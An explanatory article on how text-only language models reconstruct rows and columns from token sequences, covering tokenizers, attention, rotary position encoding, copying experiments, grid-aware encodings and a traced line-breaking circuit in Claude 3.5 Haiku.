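# How text-only language models reconstruct two-dimensional layout from token sequences

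## What a text-only model receives, and what has to be reconstructed

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its input is a one-dimensional sequence, but much written material depends on two dimensions. A number in a table belongs to the heading above it, a maze drawn in hash marks and dots has passages that run down as well as across, and a picture made of keyboard characters (ASCII art) is recognisable only when its lines are stacked in the right order. Characters that belong together are close together on a page or screen but may be far apart in the sequence the model receives, and nothing in that sequence marks one character as lying above another.

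Language models can still handle some of this material, although nobody set out to teach them to. Researchers have therefore asked whether models reconstruct the two-dimensional layout internally and, if so, how and how reliably. The answer matters for AI safety. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that developers and users routinely discover capabilities of a large model, including problematic ones, years after its training. Reading layout may be such a capability, and safety measures that work on ordinary prose may miss meaning that appears only in rows and columns.

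### Tokens, attention and next-token training

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which are often several characters long, and the model receives only an integer for each one. Virtually all current language models use byte pair encoding, which *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) describes. A fixed rule first splits the text into pieces that roughly match words, numbers, punctuation and whitespace. Within these pieces, the algorithm starts from single bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a training corpus into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The length of a token therefore depends on how often its characters occurred side by side in the corpus, not on their position on a page.

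The line break, or newline, goes through the same process. It may have its own token or share one with other newlines. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models has merges for runs of consecutive newlines, and for runs of tabs and spaces. Tokenizers also differ in how they split numbers. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, lists GPT-4o's as grouping digits by threes and Qwen-3's as splitting them into single digits, so the same table of numbers can reach two models as sequences of different lengths.

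The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The transformer, the architecture behind these models, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can use a token's column only if an earlier layer has written information about the column, or about quantities that determine it, into the stream.

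Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight A(i, j) for each token j up to and including i, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of what it reads from those tokens, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at i. A head that put nearly all its weight on the cell directly above the current one would, in effect, fetch that cell's content. The weights depend on both the tokens' content and their positions, which the position encoding supplies.

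Pretraining trains a model only to assign a high probability to the token that comes next. The model receives no image of the page and no column numbers, but knowledge of layout can still improve its predictions. In text with a fixed line width, for example, predicting the next newline well requires the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced the mechanism one model uses for this task, and they note that even tiny models can do it, given enough context.

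### Rows, columns and a three-line example

Layout means the arrangement of characters in rows and columns in a fixed-width font, where every character takes up the same horizontal space. A character's row is the number of newlines before it, so the first line is row 0. Its column is the number of characters since the last newline, including the character itself. Gurnee and colleagues call this second count the "line character count", and for a token of several characters they count through its last character.

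Anyone who has the text can work out both numbers by counting. A model has to count from tokens, and the integer that stands for a token does not reveal how many characters the token has. The model must have learned that separately for each token in its vocabulary. A very small grid is enough to show the difficulty:

```
..#.
.##.
....
```

Each line of this grid has 4 characters and a newline, so the cell above any other is always 5 characters back. In a grid of width w, the distance is w + 1. If each character were its own token, an attention head could retrieve the cell above by always attending 5 tokens back, without computing a row or column.

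Suppose a tokenizer splits the lines as follows, though a real one might split them differently.

```
[..][#][.][newline]
[.][##][.][newline]
[....][newline]
```

On line two, the token that holds the upper neighbour of the last column is 4 tokens back. On line three it is 2 tokens back. The distances for all the cells are these:

| Distance in tokens to the cell above | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
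|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line two | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Line three | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No single distance in tokens leads back to the text directly above any more. The token [....] also lies beneath three different tokens, so a model that needs all three has to collect them from separate positions and keep them in order. When lines differ in length, the distance varies even in characters, because it equals the length of the previous line plus one for the newline.

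Irregular distances matter because common position encodings are much better suited to retrieval at a fixed distance than at a distance that changes with the input, as *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper's remedy is to give each token a row number and a column number, with the newline as the row separator. However, these columns count tokens, and token columns do not line up in the small grid either. The last cell of each line falls in the third token on lines one and two, but in the first token on line three.

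### Four claims and the evidence for each

Suppose a model receives the grid and correctly answers that the cell above the second hash mark on line two is also a hash mark. Discussions of the subject often conflate four claims of different strength about such a case: that the model answers correctly, that researchers can decode the layout from its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), that the model uses what they decode, and that the ability holds when the same content is presented in another format.

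The evidence that a model can answer correctly is a test score, which has to be higher than guessing or any shortcut in the material would produce. For example, Wen and colleagues suspected that models copy a long string by finding an earlier stretch that resembles what they have just written and continuing as that stretch continued. This works as long as the stretches are distinct. When the researchers built strings from repeated blocks, frontier models became less accurate as more of the repetition was left intact. Their success on ordinary strings therefore did not show that they located positions in the string.

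Interpreting a model's failure also requires a control. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) asked eight models to write short programs that draw pictures. When the prompt gave the place and size of every shape, the typical program from each model reproduced the geometry exactly. When the prompt named only a subject and the model had to compose the picture, average scores from one automated judge ranged from 1.75 to 3.57 out of 5. Without the fully specified task, poor programming could have explained the low scores.

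Researchers train a probe to test whether the layout is decodable. A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as the column, as ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the residual stream at one token. Researchers fit w and b on one set of texts and check the estimates on another, usually by R², the share of the variation that the estimates account for. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with an R² of 0.985. They caution that this does not mean the model represents the count along a straight line, and they found that it represents the count along a curve in several dimensions.

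A high R² can also reflect information that is obvious from the prompt. A prompt about a house on a hill, for example, already implies roughly where the house will go. Nedungadi and colleagues therefore fitted the same regression to word statistics of the prompt, and only the difference between the two R² values is evidence about the model. For one model, GLM-4 32B, the word statistics gave an R² of 0.121 for the coarse layout of its later drawings, and the activations gave 0.318.

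A probe tests for a quantity that a researcher has chosen, so it may miss other quantities that the model distinguishes. Features can suggest what these are. A feature is a direction in activation space that an algorithm finds without labels and that is active for some recognizable property of the input. Among the ten million features that Gurnee and colleagues had for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one was active on a word when the line had reached between about 35 and 55 characters. Like a probe result, this is a correlation between an activation and a property of the text.

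Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, which means editing the activations or the input and observing how the output changes. One common intervention removes the component along a unit vector v from the residual stream by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. Another, activation patching, inserts activations recorded on a different input. A third blocks attention from one token to another. Each should be compared with a random edit of the same size, because almost any damage to a network lowers its score.

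Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give an example of information that a probe can find in a model even though the model's accuracy does not depend on it. They trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the last one still open. Nesting depth is a running count, as row and column are, and a probe could read it from the residual stream (on the harder versions of the task, estimates and true depth correlated at about 0.67). Removing the depth directions on those versions did not lower accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by almost 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. However, further tests indicated that the depth directions help to compute where attention goes.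 The networks had just two layers with one head each, so the result is more a caution against inferring use from probes than a finding about large models.

A model can also use information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A failed probe is thus weak evidence that a model lacks a representation of layout. Even when a probe succeeds, the features closest to its direction need not be the ones that drive behaviour, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* when they examined a probe for truthfulness.

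Nedungadi and colleagues moved a shape in a half-written drawing program by changing its coordinates, and two models then continued drawing far more often than when the shape stayed in place. This shows that the models respond to geometry already in the text. The researchers had also decoded a layout from the models' activations, but they point out that showing this layout produces the response would require editing the activations themselves.

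Showing that the ability holds across formats requires testing the same content in several text formats, with the difficulty otherwise equal. Results from a single format can mislead. When Nedungadi and colleagues let their models write SVG, a common markup language for graphics, instead of an unfamiliar set of drawing commands, scores rose by 0.37 on the five-point scale, even with all pictures at the same low resolution, probably because the models had seen SVG before. Performance also depends on whether the model is reading a layout or producing one. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that models interpret character layouts well but struggle to construct them.

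### Text-only models and multimodal models given text

A text-only model has been trained only on text and code. A multimodal model has also been trained on images, and it is still multimodal when a user gives it only text. In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) report that Google's multimodal Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 per cent on their main navigation tasks. This shows that a model can solve these tasks from text input, but not whether training on text alone would have been enough.

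The best evidence on whether visual training helps comes from comparing text-only models with multimodal models built on them, and the results conflict. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues tested both kinds on written descriptions of scenes. Qwen2.5-72B scored 42.6 per cent and its multimodal counterpart 45.5. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also found that models with visual training did better. But Sidhu and Hockenmaier saw no clear pattern across four pairs. On navigation, the multimodal version was ahead in one family and behind in another. On the text puzzles of *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), visual training made no difference to Qwen3-32B, and adding a picture of the puzzle lowered accuracy to 2.8 per cent.

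Image training can change how a model processes text. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer to look up items in text, first on text alone and then partly on images of the same material. Its accuracy on text longer than any in training rose from 37.2 to 69.5 per cent. When trained only on text, the model had relied on the order of the items. Training on images, which have no such order, led it to rely more on matching items by content.

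In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened on larger models. Removing a direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B's activations lowered its accuracy on a text-based navigation task by 27.6 percentage points, but did not lower its accuracy on logical expressions. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered accuracy by 2 points. In the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, however, a direction taken from its multimodal relative did affect performance, more on spatial tasks than on logical ones. Qwen2.5-7B had evidently learned from text part of what training on images later strengthened.

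Most of these comparisons describe space in sentences or coordinates, so they are only indirect evidence about layout. A coordinate pair such as (2, 1) states a position that the model would have to work out by counting in a grid of characters. Still, the comparisons are reason enough not to attribute an ability to text alone when it has been seen only in a multimodal model. It can also be unclear whether a model is text-only, because developers do not always disclose their training data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for the Qwen3 models.

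## Theory: what position encodings and tokenizers make easy or hard

To use information from the cell directly above in a grid, a transformer must identify the current token's row, its column, and the earlier token in the same column one row up. Ordinary attention can identify all three, but how easily a model learns to do this depends on its position encoding and on how the tokenizer splits the lines.

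### Rows, columns and the cell above from attention alone

Many models place a special start token before every text. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to the start token and to every newline so far, and none to anything else. At an ordinary token with r newlines before it, the start token and each newline receive a weight of 1/(r + 1). If the start token has a value of 1 and the newlines have a value of 0, the head outputs 1 on row 0, 1/2 on row 1 and 1/3 on row 2. A later part of the network can convert this output into the row number.

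The column takes two steps. Suppose another head averages over all tokens so far, and that each token's vector carries its length in characters (zero for the start token). The head then returns the average length, and the start token's share of the weight reveals how many tokens there are. Dividing the average by that share gives C, the number of characters from the beginning of the text. In a later layer, a head attends to the most recent newline and fetches the value of C stored there. The column is the difference:

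```
column = C(current token) − C(last newline)
```

In the three-line grid of the previous section, the token [##] ends at character 8 of the text, and the newline before it is character 5, so the token ends in column 3.

To find the cell above, another head must attend to a token in row r − 1 whose characters include column c. Its query must encode that row and column, and each earlier token's key must encode the token's own row and range of columns. Three layers are enough for this sketch, and large models have dozens. The sketch shows that a transformer can perform the computation, but it doesn't establish that any trained model does it this way.

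Its weak point is numerical precision. The start token's share is 1/100 on row 99 and 1/101 on row 100, a difference of about 0.0001, and models compute with rounded numbers. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this kind for transformers whose only position information is a bias on the attention scores that becomes constant beyond some distance. If such a network adds up its attention terms one by one with rounding, a running sum of identical terms eventually stops changing, just as adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,000 again with three significant digits. After a long enough run of the same token, one more copy then leaves the network's prediction exactly as it was. Making the network wider does not help. The theorem does not cover the position encoding that most current models use, and exact arithmetic would remove the limit. Still, grids and character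 pictures often contain long runs of one character, and counts are likely to go wrong there.

Tokenizers shorten runs of a repeated character by merging several characters into one token. Guo and colleagues note that under o200k_base, an OpenAI vocabulary, a run of 300 b's becomes 75 copies of a four-letter token. A run whose length is not a multiple of four may need a different token at its end. A model then has fewer items to track, but it has to combine the number of tokens with their lengths to get a column.

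### Rotary position encoding and fixed distances

Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). In each attention head, the current token has a query vector and every token it can attend to has a key vector. Their dot product is the attention score, from which the head computes its weights. RoPE divides both vectors into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. Before taking the dot product, it rotates pair j of the token at position m by the angle mθⱼ. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n is then

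```
score(m, n) = Σⱼ |qⱼ| |kⱼ| cos((m − n)θⱼ + φⱼ)
```

where qⱼ and kⱼ are the pairs, |qⱼ| and |kⱼ| their lengths, and φⱼ the angle between them before the rotation. The positions enter the score only through the distance m − n, as the derivation in *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) makes explicit.

Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed. With the common settings of 128 numbers per head and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions but soon repeat, while slow pairs distinguish distant ones. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a head's dimensions as responding to distance at several scales.

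This scheme makes retrieval at a fixed distance simple. If training makes φⱼ equal −5θⱼ in every pair, regardless of the tokens, all the cosines reach 1 at m − n = 5, and the head attends five tokens back. In a grid four characters wide, with one token per character and one per newline, the token five back is the cell directly above.

But a grid eight characters wide needs a distance of nine, so the same head would fetch the wrong cell. The model needs either a separate head for each width or queries that encode the width, which an earlier layer has to compute from the text. When the tokenizer splits the lines unevenly, as in the three-line grid, even the width is not enough. RoPE can still express the lookup if earlier layers have computed rows and columns, but its formula does not help compute them.

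### Copying as a test of finding a position

Copying a line of text onto the next line is a very simple case of the same lookup. To write token k of the copy, a model must retrieve token k of the original, and the distance between them depends on the line's length. Wen and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. They turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini.

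Some of the strings consisted of two symbols, one of which appeared 95 per cent of the time. Others grew by repeatedly joining two copies of a string with a random digit between them, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. These binary strings were between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long, and the researchers chose symbols that were each one token for the model under test, so uneven tokenization cannot explain the results. In a more practical task, the models had to rewrite 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements, generated from repeating signals, as a Python list.

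All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and their accuracy fell as length increased, often to well below 50 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right, so one error in 4,000 units made it wrong. The repetition effect described in the previous section appeared in GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen, in strings of 1,000 letters and at all four block lengths, from 4 to 10 letters. Qwen3-8B, an open model that the researchers fine-tuned on copying, still made such errors.

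Wen and colleagues conjecture that models mix the context matching described in the previous section with a second algorithm, which derives the index k and retrieves the token at that index. Context matching needs no arithmetic, but repetition makes it ambiguous.

They prove that a one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance, as in RoPE, cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols, because one layer cannot adjust how far back it attends to match the string's length. A two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy strings up to a length that grows with the size of its weights. This indicates that the architecture is not the main obstacle, but training seems to fail to find the two-layer solution.

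Experiments on small models support the conjecture. Models that the researchers trained on random strings copied random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings dominated by one symbol, where context is a weaker guide. Training on such strings fixed this, but only up to the lengths seen in training. In a small RoPE model, some first-layer attention went to the fixed markers around the input, which could supply a position, and some followed matching context. The last layer attended to the correct token and also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. When strings exceeded the training length, the attention to the markers broke up. The only evidence for the frontier models is their pattern of errors, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no full theory of why deeper RoPE models fail.

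Guo and colleagues found similar failures in tests published in October 2026. They ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at two reasoning settings each, up to medium, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 without reasoning, on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on long runs of one letter they sometimes wrote far too many or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 69 of 250 attempts on strings of one repeated letter, and never did so on random strings. Empty replies may have causes other than losing track of position, so the failure rate does not measure only how well a model finds its position. Neither group tested any later model, and it is still unknown whether the newest ones fail.

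Copying errors also occur in ordinary documents, as Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Copying Is Hard* when they asked smaller models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The models erred by switching to a plausible but wrong word mid-passage or by continuing past the passage's end. These errors were concentrated where the model gave the next source token and its strongest competitor nearly equal scores. Adding a component that adjusted these close decisions, without changing the model itself, raised the share of exact copies by about 35 per cent in relative terms. The task also required the models to identify the right passage, so it tests position less directly than copying a whole string does.

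### Building the grid into the position encoding

Wen and colleagues call their encoding with row and column numbers 2D-RoPE. The first token has coordinates (0, 0). Each later token takes its coordinates from the token before it:

```
after an ordinary token:  (r, c) → (r, c + 1)
after a newline:          (r, c) → (r + 1, 0)
```

Half of each head's dimension pairs then rotate according to the row and the other half according to the column. A head can learn to attend one row up at the same column, and the same setting works for lines of any length. In a copying task with the original on one line and the copy on the next, the correct source is always one row up at a fixed column offset.

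One-layer models with this encoding, trained on strings of at most 100 symbols, copied strings more than 1,000 times as long without error. Twelve-layer models did so at up to 100 times the training length. No standard encoding worked at nearly such long lengths. These models were trained only to copy, so the researchers also pretrained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text, changing only the position encoding, and then fine-tuned each one to copy lopsided binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of strings copied exactly at four lengths.

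| Model size | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 350M | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730M | RoPE | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730M | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.4B | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4B | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

RoPE and 2D-RoPE perform nearly equally within the training length, and the grid helps at longer lengths. How much it helps on the recursive strings, which were not part of the fine-tuning, is uncertain. For the largest 2D-RoPE model, the paper's main results give 87.3 per cent at 8K, but its appendix gives 1.8 per cent for what appears to be the same model and learning rate. In both sets of results, 2D-RoPE is well ahead of RoPE at lengths shorter than 8K.

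The grid made little difference to ordinary language modelling. In a longer run with 730 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the loss (a measure of prediction error) on held-out web text was 2.381 with RoPE and 2.388 with 2D-RoPE. Either knowing a token's column seldom helps to predict web text, or models with RoPE already obtain most of the useful column information by other means. The comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

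2D-RoPE depends on newlines. When the researchers separated the original from the copy with an asterisk instead, the encoding lost most of its advantage. Their alternative, Auto-2D-RoPE, learns the coordinates. At each layer, it computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from a token's vector, u and v, and updates the coordinates as follows:

```
next column = u × column + v
next row    = row + (1 − u)
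```

When u and v are near 1, the position moves one column to the right, and when both are near 0, it moves to column zero of the next row. Any token can therefore come to act as a line break. Auto-2D-RoPE still copied strings longer than those in training when an asterisk replaced the newline.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar result without a grid, by encoding each token's distance from the last delimiter. Ordinary RoPE rotates queries and keys, so position affects how much weight a token receives but not the content that a head fetches from a delimiter. Their variant also rotates the fetched content by an angle that depends on the distance. Four heads do this with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens, which amounts to recording the distance's remainder after division by each number. For example, a distance of 18 leaves the remainders 3, 4, 7 and 5, and no other distance below 5 × 7 ×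 11 × 13 = 5,005 leaves the same four. A second layer then attends to the source token with the right remainders.

Two-layer networks of this kind, trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, copied every test string near that length. Six-layer RoPE models copied 97 per cent of random strings and 26 per cent of strings of one repeated letter, with large differences between training runs. The two-layer networks' accuracy on random strings stayed at about 98 per cent on average up to a length of 5,000 and fell to 0.35 per cent at 5,008. The remainders begin to repeat at 5,005, so a collapse just past that length is strong evidence that the networks used them to find positions.

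If newlines were the delimiters, a token's distance from the preceding newline would be its column, counted in tokens. Locating a token in a grid of many lines would also require its row, because every line has a token at distance 3 from its newline.

### Encodings for tables and grid puzzles

Table researchers have long given models explicit coordinates. *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering* (2025) describes how an earlier model, TAPAS, adds learned row and column vectors to each token's vector. The paper also compares ordinary position numbers with numbers that restart in every cell. *TableLoRA* (2025) adds row and column vectors to a large language model through a small trainable component, so that the model can infer whether two cells share a row or column.

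These encodings count columns in cells, so a long entry does not displace its neighbours. However, software has to divide the table into cells before the model receives it, and a picture made of characters has no cells. 2D-RoPE works on any text with line breaks but counts columns in tokens, so neither approach counts them in characters. Auto-2D-RoPE could in principle learn to do so by making v proportional to a token's length in characters, but the copying experiments did not require this.

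Puzzles in which each cell is one token avoid the problem. In *The role of positional encodings in the ARC Benchmark*, Costa, Freire and Oliveira (2025) used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. One puzzle's rule is to draw a line between two cells of the same colour at opposite ends of a row. The researchers trained one copy of CodeT5+, a language model for code, on 1,000 examples of this puzzle and another copy on the same examples turned by 90 degrees. The two versions are equally hard for a person, but the model did considerably better on the horizontal one.

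CodeT5+ has a position encoding that favours nearby tokens, but cells in one column are far apart in the sequence. When the researchers changed the encoding to favour the relevant cells in the vertical version, performance improved markedly. This shows that distance is an obstacle, but the change also revealed which cells mattered, so it is not a general remedy.

Costa and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on ten ARC tasks, one task at a time, and counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right. An encoding with separate horizontal and vertical coordinates beat the original one-dimensional encoding at every model size, even when the one-dimensional version had brackets to mark the rows. The two-dimensional encoding also beat RoPE with 10,000 training examples per task, but RoPE was slightly ahead with 100,000.

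A built-in grid thus reduces the number of examples a model needs, and in the copying experiments it also helped the model generalize to much longer inputs. However, RoPE, which doesn't encode rows or columns, was sufficient for the ARC tasks with enough examples. Large language models train on far more text than any of these networks, so they may learn to compute a layout that their position encoding doesn't provide, at least for the line lengths and formats common in their training data. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a count of the characters on the current line, although its input doesn't include that number.

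## Reverse-engineering: how one model keeps track of the right-hand margin

Emails, source code, scanned articles and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count to predict where those lines end. In work first published online in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation from the incoming tokens to the predicted newline.

### A word that does not fit

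The main example is a passage wrapped at about 50 characters. Its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The obvious next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. That would bring the line to 52, so the model should predict a newline. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 47 with its space and full stop, so the model should continue on the same line.

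Nothing in the passage states the limit. The model has to infer it from the earlier lines, each of which gives a lower bound (its own length) and an upper bound (the length it would have had with one more word). The rest is simple arithmetic:

```
characters remaining = line width − characters used = 50 − 42 = 8
" aluminum." needs 10  →  break the line
" tin" needs 4         →  continue
```

The researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted newlines in the correct places with high probability by the third line.

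The researchers first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of line width and position. Features were a better starting point. The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raise or lower each other's activity on a given prompt. It contained separate features for the number of characters used so far on the line, the width of the previous line, the distance to the limit and the expected next word.

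### How attention heads add up token lengths

The model has learned to encode each token's length in its embedding, the fixed vector that represents the token when it enters the network. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, and found that the averages formed a roughly circular pattern in order of length.

Attention heads in layer 0, the first layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, turn these lengths into a character count for the current line. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head puts all its attention on the preceding newline. After that it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to a maximum range, until the newline receives none. The share of attention on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains so far. The head's output corresponds to that number times the average token length,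 about 4 characters, corrected when the tokens in range are longer or shorter than average. The sketch in the previous section instead added up all characters from the beginning of the text and subtracted the total at the last newline.

One such attention head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and then to the previous four to eight tokens. While all its attention is on the newline, its output favours character counts between 5 and 20 and suppresses counts between 30 and 80. When none of its attention is there, the output favours a count of about 40, or eight tokens of five characters each. Short tokens within the attended span lower this estimate towards 10 to 35, and long tokens raise it. When attention is split between the newline and other tokens, the output is a mixture of the two.

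This head does little to distinguish a line of 60 characters from one of 100, because the newline is out of range in both. Other heads switch away from the newline at other distances, and their summed outputs cover the whole line. The five most important heads in layer 0 together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure but can also use layer 0's estimate, and eleven heads across the two layers reach an R² of 0.97. The researchers left out each layer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron, because the attention heads affected the count about four times as much.

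The resulting count is an estimate. Probes trained to read it after layer 1 had a typical (root mean square) error of 5 characters.

### Why the count lies on a curve

For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with that count. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. Within these six dimensions, the averages form a continuous, twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. Such a curve is called a manifold, and the count alone fixes a point's place on it.

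Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. The feature mentioned earlier, active between about 35 and 55 characters, overlaps one active between about 45 and 65, and two features are active at once for most character counts. The stretches become wider as the count rises, so the features distinguish 10 from 20 more sharply than 110 from 120. A reconstruction from the ten features alone follows the curve closely. The researchers found nearly the same stretches when they extracted larger and smaller sets of features from the model, which suggests that the division is not an artifact of the extraction algorithm.

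Storing the count on a curve allows the vectors for all counts to have similar lengths and differ in direction. A single direction, with a longer vector for a higher count, seems simpler, but high counts would need very long vectors. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to survive the noise in the network, so if count 1 has length δ, count 150 needs length 150δ. Transformers also rescale their vectors before each component reads them, which largely removes differences in length.

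The other difficulty arises when the model compares the count with the line width. If count i and width k each lay along a single direction, the attention score, being a dot product, would be proportional to i × k. It would rise steadily with i and have no peak where the line is nearly full. On a circle, the comparison works. Place count i at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk, and let the head rotate one of them by ωε. The score is then

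```
score(i, k) = cos(ω(i − k + ε))
```

which is highest at i = k − ε, just before the limit, for every line width. This is the trigonometry of RoPE with characters in place of tokens. A single circle gives a broad peak, and further dimensions make it narrower. The circle is a simplification, but a fairly close one: combinations of circles with different periods explained at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

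Packing many counts into six dimensions also produces ripples in the similarity between their vectors. Vectors for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart are slightly similar again. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The ripples therefore need no explanation specific to text, because they appear whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions.

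### Boundary heads

The model stores a line's width at the newline that ends it, where a separate family of features is active according to the line's length. To detect that the current line is nearly full, attention heads called boundary heads compare this stored width with the running count at the current token, using queries that carry the count and keys that carry the width.

Gurnee and colleagues trained one set of probes for the 150 possible counts and another for the 150 possible widths, then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, a count was most similar to the equal width, but the similarity never exceeded about 0.25. After the query and key weights of a boundary head transformed the two sets, the maximum similarity was close to 1, and a count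 was most similar to slightly larger widths. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. The boundary head thus rotates one curve onto the other with a small offset, so for any line width it attends strongly to the newline when the line is a few characters short of its limit.

A single boundary head leaves the number of remaining characters ambiguous. For example, the first head the researchers examined gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. The model has three such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. The first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the three outputs forms a two-dimensional curve on which the different distances to the margin are evenly spaced.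 Similar groups, usually of about three heads, occur in several layers.

It is still unknown how the model determines a single line width when earlier lines differ in length. The researchers suggest it might use the length of the longest line so far, or an average that gives recent lines more weight.

### From space remaining to a newline

Whether to break a line with 8 characters remaining depends on the next word. About a third of the way through the network, the features for an approaching limit are active regardless of what that word is. Later features combine the remaining space with the expected next word. Some are active only when the word is too long to fit, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others are active when the word only just fits, and they lower that probability. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature in the attribution graph was one of those that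 raise the probability of a newline. Its two strongest inputs were a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit.

The model uses simple geometry to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next token. About 90 per cent of the way through the network, the researchers averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Adding a vector from one set to a vector from the other gives a point for each combination of remaining space and token length, and a plane separates the combinations in which the token fits from those in which it does not.

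On real text, this plane distinguished positions followed by a newline from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen newline position scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91 per cent of the time. The remaining errors occur partly because the plane uses only three dimensions and partly because the model sometimes predicts the next word incorrectly.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does not seem to use the more thorough method of taking probability away from every word that is too long to fit and giving it to the newline. Its predictions at the ends of lines were quite different from its predictions for the same text without newlines. The researchers did not work out how the model handles words made of several tokens.

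### Editing the count and distracting the heads

The findings so far could describe information that the model does not use. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count directions from one early layer. The model's prediction error rose considerably where the next token was a newline and hardly at all elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

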